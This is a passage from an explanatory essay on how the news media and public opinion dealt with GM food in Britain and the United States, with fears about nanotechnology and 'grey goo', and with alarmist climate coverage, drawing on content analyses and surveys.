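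Food manufacturers and retailers quickly dropped GM ingredients. Protesters damaged experimental crops, commercial planting became unlikely, and organic farming gained support. Durant and Lindsey judged that British opinion had shifted from cautious approval in 1996 to skeptical disapproval by late 1999. Promoters of nanotechnology soon treated the GM backlash as the precedent to avoid.

### Two American scares without a comparable turn

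In May 1999, while British newspapers were still covering the dispute, John Losey and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that monarch butterfly caterpillars had died in the laboratory after eating pollen from GM corn. The monarch is a popular insect in the United States, and the study drew large environmental groups into the debate. Nisbet and Huge think this and other events hurt biotechnology companies, but American regulation hardly changed.

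Critics got what looked like a better opportunity the following year. StarLink was a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Larry Bohlen, an environmentalist, suspected it was getting into human food, so he sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found traces of the corn. He then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be interested. The *Washington Post* published the story on September 18, 2000, and Kraft Foods recalled the shells four days later. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, faced estimated losses of $100 million. In December reporters learned that the Environmental Protection Agency had known since 1997 that the corn was in the food supply. But American editors did not treat StarLink as a political scandal, and public concern about GM crops remained minimal in polls.

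Nisbet and Huge tried to explain this with a content analysis of 767 items on GM crops published in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004. They scored each frame 0 if it was absent from an item, 1 if present and 2 if dominant. Policy details averaged 1 or more in four of the six periods they compared. Political strategy never averaged more than 0.63, and ethics never more than 0.38. In 2001 coverage of stem cell research, which became a major national controversy, strategy averaged 1.02 and ethics 0.62. GM crops were never a leading story, even in 2000, when the two papers published 155 articles on them, compared with 774 on the custody dispute over Elián González, a Cuban boy.

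American coverage also came from different kinds of reporters than British coverage did. From 2000 to 2002, business reporters wrote 32% of the American items, while political and general reporters wrote 12%, or about 15% excluding opinion pieces. In the British sample, political and general reporters together wrote an average of 46% of news articles. A business reporter covering StarLink would naturally ask about recalls and share prices, but a political reporter might have asked what officials knew in 1997.

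In *Mass media framing of biotechnology news* (2007), Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues directly compared the two countries' coverage from 1990 to 2001. They used software to count words and phrases about benefits and about "dread" risks, meaning risks that are catastrophic or recall memorable disasters.

| Newspaper and subject | Benefit terms | Dread-risk terms | Benefits per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
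| London *Times*, farming and food | 621 | 598 | 1.04 |
| *Washington Post*, farming and food | 574 | 670 | 0.86 |
| London *Times*, medicine | 1,253 | 309 | 4.06 |
| *Washington Post*, medicine | 1,445 | 728 | 1.98 |

The American newspaper was the more negative of the two on farming and food, although the backlash happened in Britain. Marks and colleagues also found that *The Times* covered the Pusztai affair evenly, while both papers stressed the risk in the monarch story. But the only British papers in this sample were *The Times* and the *Sunday Times*, which Durant and Lindsey had classed among those that did not campaign, so the result is little guide to what readers of the *Daily Mail* or the *Mirror* saw. It does show that a newspaper could stress the dangers of GM food for years without a comparable backlash following in its country.

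Several other differences could explain the American calm. The United States had no recent food disaster like BSE, and neither Congress nor the White House took up GM food as a major issue. The StarLink story also broke during a close presidential race, and the disputed Florida vote count soon displaced it in the news. Food First, an advocacy group that wanted more critical voices in the press, found that 31 of the 40 opinion articles it counted on GM food in leading American newspapers and magazines from September 1999 to August 2001 supported the technology. Nisbet and Huge argue that the industry benefited most from early decisions that kept the debate technical and in the hands of regulators. Low coverage may have helped keep concern low, but editors may also have given the subject little space because readers weren't worried.

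### Social amplification of risk

Researchers developed a framework called social amplification of risk in the late 1980s to explain why a hazard that experts consider minor can alarm a whole country, while a more serious one gets little attention. It treats news of a hazard as a signal that scientists, reporters, campaigners and officials pass on. Each can strengthen the signal or weaken it (known as attenuation) by choosing what to repeat, add or leave out. People then act on the version they receive, for example by no longer buying a product or by demanding new laws. Those reactions produce further news and can spread the damage to other products.

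The British episode fits this description well. Pusztai's signal began as one unpublished experiment on rats. Television reported it to a national audience, the campaigning newspapers connected it to BSE and corporate influence, and opposition politicians raised it in Parliament. A quarter of the articles on GM food in January 1999 mentioned BSE or a related term. When food companies dropped GM ingredients, shoppers could take the withdrawal as a sign that something was wrong with the ingredients.

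Researchers can rarely test the framework, because they can't predict a scare and survey people beforehand. Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002) did so in *The media and genetically modified foods*, using attitude data from before, during and after the increase in British reporting in spring 1999. Perceived risk rose with the coverage and fell again afterward. Perceived benefit fell and did not recover, and Frewer and colleagues describe it as apparently "permanently depressed". Trust in the institutions responsible for protecting the public did not change.

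A poll that asked only about fear would have missed the lasting loss. One likely reason for that loss is that GM soya and corn offered shoppers few visible benefits, since companies had designed these crops mainly to raise yields and cut farmers' costs. Once supermarkets had removed GM ingredients, British consumers also had little chance to form a better opinion through experience. In early February 1999, a MORI poll had found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions on food safety. The coverage may have done little further harm to trust partly because BSE had already damaged it, although people can distrust ministers and still trust regulators.

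The surveys had no control group, since everyone in Britain could see the coverage. Marks and colleagues point out that Frewer and colleagues did not measure how the coverage framed GM food, so their results can't separate the effect of the phrase "Frankenstein food" from the effect of the number of stories. The reporting they examined ran from 1998 to 2000, which is too short a period to show that any effect was permanent.

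Some researchers doubt that the framework explains much. HSE (2001), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive that examined risk reporting in early 1999, concluded that the framework raises useful questions but doesn't give a coherent account of how media affect their audiences. The report describes people as sophisticated users of news, and journalists as responding to public concerns as well as shaping them. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor, because an amplifier makes a sound louder whether or not anyone wants to hear it. In Durant and Lindsey's alternative, which is closer to resonance, coverage grows when it matches concerns people already have, those concerns then grow with the coverage, and politicians respond to both.

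### What opponents believe and what they know

Many Americans opposed GM food despite the quiet coverage. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans who matched the national population in gender, age and income, and found that 64% opposed it. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits or how small the risks. These "absolute" opponents made up 45% of the whole sample. They were more prone to disgust in general than other respondents, and more disgusted by the idea of eating GM food.

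If Scott and colleagues are right, better safety evidence would change few of these people's minds. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, disputed their reading of the data. In their reanalysis, the perceived harm of GM food explained 30 times more of the variation in absolute opponents' moral judgments than disgust did. Disgust was no longer a significant predictor once they accounted for perceived harm and anger. They also argued against taking the survey answers literally, since agreeing with a hypothetical statement about ignoring risks does not prove that someone would do so.

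The original researchers rejected this in a reply, *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States, France and Germany* later surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 1,599 people. Most opponents in all three countries again said that genetically engineering food should be banned regardless of risks and benefits, including 93% of opponents in France and 87% in Germany. The answer is easy to reproduce, but its meaning remains uncertain, because someone who believes GM food is dangerous may not be able to set that belief aside when a researcher asks them to. Gray and Schein's objection therefore still has force, and it would be premature to conclude that these opponents can't be persuaded.

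*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) compared how much people thought they knew with how much they did know. According to CU Boulder's account of the research (*Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds*, 2019), the researchers questioned more than 2,000 American and European adults. Participants first rated their understanding of GM food and then judged statements about science, such as "All plants and animals have DNA". Five of the statements concerned genetics. The researchers scored each answer from −3 to 3, with positive scores for correct answers, and added up the scores.

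In the American sample, stronger opponents scored lower and were more confident in their understanding. Among people with milder views, the more confident tended to know more, but among the strongest opponents they tended to know less. The results were similar in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering, but not for climate change. Party cues may help explain that exception, since a person who takes an opinion on warming from a party may not need to feel well informed about the science.

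Writing for the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, Robinson (2019) complained in *Are GM food opponents stupid?* that the paper seemed to confirm the low opinion that the technology's promoters have of their critics. The test does have an important limit, since someone who opposes GM food because a few companies own the seeds could fail every genetics question and still be right about who owns them. The researchers also questioned people only once, so they can't say whether ignorance leads to opposition or something else produces both. Nor can they say whether the coverage of 1999 left Britons better or worse informed. That would have required knowledge tests before and after the coverage, and Frewer and colleagues' surveys measured attitudes instead.

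### Did newspapers cause the backlash?

Many British scientists and ministers thought that the press had turned the public against GM food. The best evidence for their view is that perceived risk rose and fell with the coverage, and that food companies retreated within months of the February campaigns. *News coverage of biotechnology debates* (2003) argues that media probably influence opinion more on science and technology than on other subjects, because people have few other sources of information. Most Britons could not judge a rat experiment for themselves. Durant and Lindsey also found claims about the harmful effects of "Frankenfoods" only in the campaigning papers, which had commercial motives. The *Daily Mail* and the *Express* were competing fiercely for readers, and each tried to outdo the other in opposing GM food.

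But much of the opposition came before the campaigns. The supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients ten months before the *Daily Mail* announced its campaign, and four months before Pusztai appeared on television. *The politics of GM food* (1999), from the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, describes studies its researchers began in 1995 and published in 1997, in which members of the public already doubted the regulation of GM food and the people in charge of it. It argues that officials kept misreading these doubts as fear of a physical hazard. Newspaper campaigns also don't work on every subject. The *Sunday Times* had earlier campaigned alone, without success, against the accepted scientific view of AIDS.

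Evidence from other countries also weakens the case against the newspapers. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, in *Biotechnology and the European public*, found widespread opposition to GM food in much of Europe, where people did not read British newspapers such as the *Daily Mail*. The European Union had effectively stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, before the British campaigns began. In the United States, where coverage was quiet and the opinion pages were favorable, Scott and colleagues still found a majority opposed. American farmers had nevertheless adopted GM seed, which by about 2001 accounted for over half of the country's soybean crop and over 70% of its cotton, according to *More than a Food Fight* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

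American and British opinion on GM food may therefore have differed mainly in how much the issue mattered to people, and less in whether they approved of it. Americans who told researchers they disliked GM food did not make it an issue when they shopped or voted. British newspapers gave a similar unease a name, someone to blame and a deadline, and companies and politicians had to respond. That is a large effect, and it seems to have lastingly reduced the benefits people saw in the technology. But the newspapers' campaigns more likely sped up and enlarged an existing conflict than created one. A better test would have compared readers of campaigning and non-campaigning newspapers before and after February 1999, while allowing for people's tendency to choose newspapers that suit their views.

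More careful reporting on Pusztai would have corrected a weak claim about rats. But GM and conventional soya would still have been shipped together, so shoppers would have had no reliable way to avoid GM food.

### Labels, choice and the rules in 2026

Opponents of mandatory labels often argued that a label would look like a warning and increase fear. Vermont provided a test when it became the first American state to enforce a GM labeling law, in July 2016. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), used more than 7,800 survey responses to compare opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the country. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the national change from Vermont's:

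effect = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (rest of US after − rest of US before)

Opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the rest of the country. Comparing the two excludes the effect of anything that changed opinion equally everywhere, such as national news. Labels may have reassured people by giving them control over what they ate, or by showing that GM ingredients were already in familiar foods that had done them no obvious harm.

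The result comes from one small state that had debated labeling for years, and attitudes there might have been changing for other reasons. A federal law also overrode Vermont's within weeks, although some companies kept their labels. The finding is good evidence against the prediction that labels must cause alarm, but weaker evidence that they would reduce opposition elsewhere. In Britain, by contrast, shoppers never got the chance to get used to labeled products. EU labeling rules took effect in September 1998, and a few months later food companies responded to the campaigns by removing GM ingredients instead of labeling them.

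Many people were still wary of GM food two decades after the British campaigns. In a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories, published in 2020, a median of 48% said GM foods were unsafe to eat, 13% said they were safe, and over a third said they didn't know enough to judge. These answers do not show how much the issue mattered to respondents.

Governments have meanwhile loosened the rules for newer techniques such as gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a provisional agreement on these "new genomic techniques". It would treat plants much like ordinary crops if their changes are limited and of a kind that conventional breeding could also produce. Seed sellers would have to label these plants, but food companies would not. Plants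 with more complex changes would stay under the existing GM rules, including labeling. England opened its own route to market for gene-edited plants in November 2025, also without requiring labels on food. Shoppers could therefore eat these crops without knowing it, as British shoppers did with GM soya after 1996. The EU agreement bars organic farmers from growing either kind, so anyone avoiding them could still buy organic food.

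## Nanotechnology: a feared catastrophe that faded from the news, 2000 to 2012

In April 2003, four years after the "Frankenstein food" campaigns, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about "grey goo", a scenario in which microscopic machines copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. Newspapers had never attributed such an extreme danger to GM food, and scientists and companies working on nanotechnology feared a backlash at least as bad as the one against GM food. That backlash had not come by 2012, when most people still knew very little about nanotechnology.

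### Where grey goo came from

Nanotechnology is work with matter at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometers, or billionths of a meter. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometers thick. *News about Nanotechnology* (Thompson, 2011) traces the idea to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman and the word to the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi, who used it in 1974 for very precise engineering. Materials can behave in unexpected ways at this scale. Silver particles kill bacteria, for example, so manufacturers have put them on razor blades. Most nanotechnology on sale is similarly mundane.

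The American engineer Eric Drexler had something more ambitious in mind. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by putting atoms in place. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything a person could see, so it would first have to make copies of itself, and the copies would make more copies:

number of machines = 2^(time elapsed / time needed to make one copy)

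If copying took 1,000 seconds, one machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours. The doubling would stop when the machines ran out of energy or raw materials. Grey goo would therefore require machines that could feed on ordinary living things and survive outdoors, as well as copy themselves. Some chemists doubted that anyone could build an assembler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that chemistry would not allow a machine to pick up and place atoms the way Drexler described.

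The idea reached a wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine. He argued that self-copying technologies, including nanotechnology, could endanger the human species, and that scientists should give up some lines of research. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory and hunts people. The headlines about Prince Charles followed a few months later. In a July 2004 column for the *Independent on Sunday*, the prince wrote that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe in the scenario.

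By then Drexler had revised his warning. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so a runaway accident was unlikely, although somebody might still build such a machine on purpose. Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to prepare society for nanotechnology, agreed in the institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004), calling deliberate abuse a far bigger issue than "scary accident scenarios of nanobots run amok".

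That July, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a joint report on the technology's risks. According to *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011), the academies concluded that regulators should treat materials in nano form as new chemicals, and that scientists should investigate whether they were toxic in new ways. These recommendations gave reporters a more ordinary subject. Toxicologists could test what small particles did to lungs or fish, and regulators already had procedures for approving chemicals.

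### What newspapers printed

Newspapers had mentioned nanotechnology occasionally since the 1980s. Thompson, citing Stephens (2005), dates the main growth in coverage to the early 2000s. Friedman and Egolf (2011) made the longest count of articles about its dangers, in *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks*. They searched 20 American and nine British newspapers and two wire services from 2000 to 2009, and found 367 articles that mentioned a risk to health or the environment. That is about 37 a year across all 31 outlets, and about 6% of the articles that a general search for "nanotechnology" returned. Only 4% of the 367 articles appeared on a front page. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* together published 64 of them in ten years, compared with 155 articles on GM crops in 2000 alone.

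Fears of runaway technology dominated the early risk coverage in Britain. Friedman and Egolf found grey goo, self-copying robots or similar ideas in half of the British risk articles and fewer than a fifth of the American ones. From about 2004, reporters wrote more about scientific studies of particles and, soon after, about regulation. *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News*, from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, reports that the number of American risk stories rose from 36 in 2005 to 57 in 2006. By 2009, the number had fallen well below its 2006 level.

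Even at the height of the grey goo headlines, most British newspaper articles on nanotechnology were about other topics. *The framing of nanotechnologies in the British newspaper press* (Anderson, Allan and colleagues, 2005) examined how national newspapers framed nanotechnology around the time of the prince's intervention. The wider project covered April 2003 to June 2004 (Petersen, Anderson and colleagues, 2006, *Nanotechnology in the news*). The prince's comments on grey goo appeared in 39 of 344 articles, and reporters often treated them as celebrity news, with some support and much mockery. Safety appeared in only 9% of the coverage, mostly in the elite papers.

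Weaver, Lively and Bimber, whose 2009 study Friedman and Egolf summarize, started with 1,763 articles published from 1999 to 2008 by ten American newspapers and the Associated Press. They kept the 137 relevant ones and sorted them by whether they framed nanotechnology in terms of progress, regulation, conflict or general risk. The regulation frame surged briefly in 2005 and 2006, but reporters returned to progress when there was no dispute to cover. This pattern resembles early American coverage of GM crops.

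Thompson looked at 759 articles in the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2010, and found them overwhelmingly positive. The most common claims about both risks and benefits concerned things that might happen decades later, if ever, so readers got more speculation from promoters and critics than information about the sunscreens and coated fabrics already in shops. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* describes an analysis of American news in which 71% of items mentioned a benefit and 24% a risk. The risk mentioned most often was losing money on an investment. BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, published an analysis of national newspapers and magazines that found about 212 articles a year, also mostly on benefits.

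### Alarms that did not spread

In spring 2006, people in Germany fell ill after using a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano, and the seller recalled it. This was one of two events that could have made nanotechnology a major news story, as Arpad Pusztai's rat experiments had done for GM food. The newspapers Friedman and Egolf searched ran six articles on the recall and its aftermath. German investigators later concluded that nanoparticles had not caused the illnesses. Shoppers could easily have missed that correction, but the first reports had hardly reached them either.

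The other event involved stronger science. In May 2008 British and American researchers reported that one type of carbon nanotube, a hollow fiber thousands of times thinner than a hair, caused reactions in rodents similar to those caused by asbestos. Reporters wrote seven articles about the finding. The comparison gave them a familiar disaster to write about, because asbestos had killed many workers and ruined companies.

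In August 2009, reports emerged that two Chinese workers had died and five had developed severe health problems after working with nanoparticles in a paint factory. Friedman and Egolf found no coverage in the American newspapers they studied. The *Telegraph* in Britain and the Reuters news agency covered the deaths, but the story soon disappeared. Friedman and Egolf suggest that American editors did not consider it news because it was a workplace accident in China involving a technology few readers had heard of.

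They conclude that these newspapers were not acting as a watchdog. Regulators and scientists were raising serious questions in those years, but most stories appeared once, in one newspaper, without a follow-up, so readers could not follow the answers. However, the authors searched for articles that mentioned risks and did not assess how large the risks were. It is harder to say how much coverage would have been right for a hazard that scientists were unsure about. About half of the risk articles mentioned scientific uncertainty, usually in a sentence saying that little was known and more research was needed.

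### What people learned

Despite the grey goo headlines, few people in a British poll published the following March knew about nanotechnology. Only 29% said they had heard of it and 19% could offer any definition, right or wrong, according to Times Higher Education's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile* (2004). Of those who offered one, 68% thought the technology would make things better.

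The idea of nanotechnology as a catastrophe had also made little impression on Americans. In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie published the first nationally representative American telephone survey on nanotechnology, with 1,536 respondents. They read out five risks and asked which was the most important to avoid. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, 32% chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, 24% an arms race, 19% particles building up in the body, 14% economic disruption and 12% the uncontrolled spread of self-copying robots. Many respondents were probably hearing of some of these risks for the first time, so the answers are better evidence of which risks sounded worst than of what people had been worrying about.

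Flagg (2005), in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, reports that the same respondents answered an average of one out of three true-or-false questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. In another survey from 2004, Americans averaged about four out of six, slightly better than guessing. Flagg reviewed 20 studies and found no evidence that novels or films about nanotechnology had influenced the public.

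Public knowledge of nanotechnology stayed low despite years of mostly favorable reporting. Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys conducted in North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009. Pidgeon and colleagues report that in the 11 surveys with a comparable question about familiarity, more than 51% of participants knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology, though the share ranged from 25% to 71% between surveys. People who expected more benefits than risks outnumbered those who expected the reverse by three to one, according to *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009), a university's account of the research. But 44% had no opinion either way, which surprised Satterfield, who said researchers don't normally see so much reluctance.

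Calm news coverage avoided frightening people about nanotechnology but left them with little understanding of it. In repeated American polls, the share who had heard nothing about nanotechnology did not fall steadily. It was 42% in 2006 and 2007, 49% in 2008 and 37% in 2009, according to Besley (2010), in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*.

Any gains in public knowledge of nanotechnology were mainly among people who were already educated. *Outreach Going Wrong?* (Corley and Scheufele, 2010) compared American surveys from 2004 and 2007 that used the same six true-or-false statements, such as "A nanometer is a billionth of a meter". College graduates scored higher in 2007 than in 2004, while people who had not finished high school scored lower. One reason may be that museum exhibits and science television attract people who already know some science. About four in ten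 Americans with some college education visited a science museum in a year, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who had not finished high school.

Among people without a college degree, those who went online at least five days a week averaged 4.2 correct answers in 2007, while those who went online less averaged 3.4. Corley and Scheufele concluded that the internet could reduce the gap. They adjusted for age, gender and use of newspapers and television, but curious people may both know more and spend more time online, and each survey questioned a different group of people. The test was also an odd measure of understanding, because one correct answer was that experts consider nanotechnology "the next industrial revolution", a promoter's slogan that respondents could simply have remembered. None of the six statements was about a risk.

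### What happened when researchers supplied the information

Because so few people had an opinion on nanotechnology, researchers could test frames on people who had seen hardly any others. In *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, Cobb (2005) did this with the 2004 telephone survey. Interviewers described the technology in one of ten ways, for example by stressing its health benefits or its health risks, and then asked for opinions. Frames about specific risks and benefits changed opinions more than general statements about the merits of science. But the changes were modest, at most about 10%, according to Flagg. People who heard about health risks thought nanotechnology was riskier than others did, but did not think the risks outweighed the benefits.

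In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and four colleagues tested whether people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it. Polls seemed to support this "familiarity hypothesis", because people who said they knew more about the technology also viewed it more favorably. In December 2006, Kahan's team surveyed about 1,850 Americans online. About 1,500 answered without any new information, while 350 first read two paragraphs, one on possible benefits such as cheaper energy and better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks such as harm from inhaled particles.

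Reading the paragraphs did not change the overall balance of opinion. In *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report each group's average answer on a four-point scale, where a higher number means a greater expectation of benefits.

| Group | No information | After two paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists, who dislike interference with markets | 2.62 | 2.73 |
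| Communitarians, who favor collective action | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchists, who respect established authority | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians, who want less inequality | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Without information, communitarians were slightly more favorable than individualists. With it, they were less favorable. The divergence is the gap with information minus the gap without it:

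(2.73 − 2.54) − (2.62 − 2.70) = 0.27

Kahan's explanation is "cultural cognition", the tendency to accept claims about danger that fit one's idea of a good society. People who distrust industry are quicker to believe that a new industrial material is harmful than people who admire business. On this account, interpretations of the polls had reversed cause and effect, since people who already liked technology were more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

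The result is good evidence against the hope that balanced information will produce general approval, but weaker evidence that the public was about to split. The divergence was only 0.27 on a four-point scale, only 350 people read the paragraphs, and the difference between hierarchists and egalitarians met only a lenient statistical standard. A later survey by NC State researchers, again including Cobb, also suggests otherwise. The researchers asked about nanotechnology for medical use and human enhancement. Mentioning risks along with benefits raised support among people who had heard of the technology and lowered it only slightly among those who had not.

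Kahan and Rejeski describe two further experiments that are more useful to a journalist. In one, participants read arguments from fictional experts and tended to agree with whichever expert seemed to share their values. When both sides included experts who seemed to share their values, participants with different values disagreed less. In the other, researchers stressed that nanotechnology could protect people from threats such as arsenic in drinking water or biological weapons. This made nanotechnology itself seem more dangerous, apparently because people's anxiety about the threats carried over to it. A story about a remedy can therefore make readers more afraid of the remedy if most of the story is about the threat.

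### Why no backlash came

Kahan and Rejeski wrote in 2009 that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM food. Two years later, Pidgeon and colleagues described it as an "attenuated hazard", one that society plays down instead of amplifying. Researchers have offered several explanations for this, but none is enough alone.

The simplest explanation is that there was too little coverage to alarm anyone. The numbers support this, as does the comparison between the Magic Nano story, which got six articles, and the Pusztai affair, which led the national news for days. But editors in 2003 had a story involving a prince, a bestselling novel and the end of the world, and they soon lost interest. That may have been because readers were not worried, in which case public calm was partly the cause of the low coverage.

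Another explanation is the lack of visible victims. Friedman and Egolf found no accident large enough to keep reporters on the subject, and Pidgeon and colleagues contrast this with the reactor accident at Fukushima in 2011. The Chinese deaths suggest that victims would have kept the subject in the news only if they were near the audience and harmed by something the audience also used. British shoppers in 1999 could imagine themselves as victims because they were already eating GM soya.

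Few shoppers could tell which products contained nanomaterials. By 2010 manufacturers claimed to use nanotechnology in more than 1,000 products, most of them for health and fitness, but the law generally didn't require labels. Michael Siegrist and Carmen Keller found that a label made people see more risk and less benefit, according to Pidgeon and colleagues, so the absence of labels may have kept concern down. But GM labels in Vermont had the opposite effect, and hidden ingredients helped cause the British revolt against GM soya, so secrecy isn't a reliable way to keep people calm.

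The type of product may matter more, because sunscreen and tennis rackets are easy to avoid, while soya was in much of the food supply. Siegrist found in a separate survey that people preferred ordinary food to food that nanotechnology had made healthier. Companies might have met more resistance if they had started with food.

Governments and scientists had also acted earlier than they did with GM food. The Royal Society reported before most products were on sale, and in November 2006 the American environmental regulator announced that makers of products using nanosilver would have to show that the products did no harm. Pidgeon and colleagues note that environmental groups such as Greenpeace tried to stay involved in the debate, in sharp contrast to the debate over biotechnology. Researchers in Europe and North America ran at least 18 projects in which members of the public discussed the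 technology at length. These projects may have helped indirectly by giving campaigners and scientists somewhere to argue outside the press, but they can't have reassured the public directly, because about half of the public had never heard of nanotechnology. University scientists and engineers, not campaigners, raised risks most often in the articles Friedman and Egolf studied, which made it harder to present the dispute as one between science and its opponents.

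Politicians also did not turn nanotechnology into a party issue the way they had climate change. In Kahan's survey, 55% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats who had read nothing new about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Pidgeon and colleagues add that people who know nothing about nanotechnology tend to judge it as they judge new technology in general, which most of them consider useful.

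The absence of a nearby accident and of a political fight seem the most convincing of these explanations, because the British backlash against GM food followed a recent food disaster and an opposition leader took it up. Early regulation may have helped prevent an accident and a political fight over nanotechnology, but there is no otherwise identical country where regulators ignored the technology to compare against. Friedman and Egolf warned that people who had read so little about the risks might react with anger and distrust if a serious accident happened. No accident that serious had happened by 2012.

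## Climate change as catastrophe: fear, doom and fatigue, 2006 to 2026

Grey goo lasted about a year as a newspaper story, but journalists and campaigners have presented climate change as a catastrophe for two decades. Climate coverage therefore offers far more evidence about how frightening messages affect people who keep hearing them. Critics have long argued that such messages make people feel helpless, or that audiences tire of them. Researchers have tested the claim about helplessness in large experiments, but the claim about fatigue rests on surveys and counts of articles and is harder to support.

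### Twenty years of alarm

Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in American cinemas in May 2006. It included an animation of the sea flooding Manhattan, and the closing credits listed things viewers could do, such as buying efficient light bulbs. In *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010), the psychologist Jessica Nolan found that after watching the film, people knew more about the causes of warming, were more concerned and said they were more willing to cut their emissions. In a second study, she found that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action.

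That August the linguist Gill Ereaut and the writer Nat Segnit described much of Britain's climate coverage as alarmist and called the most sensational examples "climate porn". Their report, *Warm Words* (2006), was written for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank. According to Resilience's *Media attacked for 'climate porn'*, they thought the overuse of alarming images was a "counsel of despair" that left people feeling helpless, and that newspapers used cataclysmic imagery partly for commercial reasons. They also found stories about small household measures "mundane, domestic and uncompelling". A reader who saw both kinds of story could reasonably doubt that such small measures would prevent a catastrophe.

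DeSmog, a blog that campaigns against climate denial, praised the analysis in *Communicating on Climate* (2006) and said it applied well beyond Britain. In *The missing repertoire* (2006), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt noted that the phrase "climate porn" got most of the attention, although he found other parts of the report more interesting. But Ereaut and Segnit had analyzed texts without testing them on readers, so they could only predict that readers would feel helpless.

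The other complaint, that people tire of being frightened, got its name from *Apocalypse Fatigue*, a 2009 essay by Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, two critics of the environmental movement. Public concern about climate change was falling at the time, and they thought apocalyptic warnings were part of the reason. The recession and hardening Republican opposition explain the fall better, so it is weak evidence of fatigue.

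The argument started again in July 2017, when *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth" by David Wallace-Wells. The article described the famine, lethal heat and economic collapse that could follow if emissions stayed high, and it became the most read in the magazine's history. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected that it exaggerated some of the evidence, including the danger from methane in thawing permafrost. With two co-authors, he also argued that doomsday stories could do as much harm as denial. Mann could check the permafrost claim against published research, but whether frightened readers give up is a question outside his expertise in climate science.

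Greta Thunberg began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, aged 15. "I want you to panic," she told business and political leaders in Davos the following January. Her message was as alarming as Wallace-Wells's article, but it came with a movement people could join, and by September 2019 millions had marched. *The Greta Thunberg Effect* (Sabherwal et al., 2021), a survey of 1,303 American adults, found that those who knew more about her were more confident that people could reduce climate change by acting together, and more willing to take part. People who already liked activism were probably more likely to follow the news about her, so the survey can't show that she changed anyone's mind.

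In May 2019 the *Guardian* told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change", and "global heating" to "global warming". Its editor, Katharine Viner, thought "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle". The new words seem to have had little effect on readers. *Upping the Ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) compared news stories that used "crisis", "emergency" or "change" and found no increase in engagement from the stronger terms. Većkalov and colleagues' 27-country test had also found no added effect from the word "crisis".

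The idea of catastrophe did reach young people. *Climate Anxiety in Children and Young People* (Caroline Hickman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". It is unclear how many meant it literally, or whether they did less about the climate than the other respondents. The school strikes came from the same generation, so a bleak view of the future evidently doesn't stop everyone from acting.

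### The theory of fear appeals

McQueen (2018) explains that climate campaigners like fear appeals because people find it hard to get motivated about a slow and distant problem, and fear might make it more salient. The most widely used theory of when fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, a person who meets a warning first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. Someone who sees little threat ignores the message.

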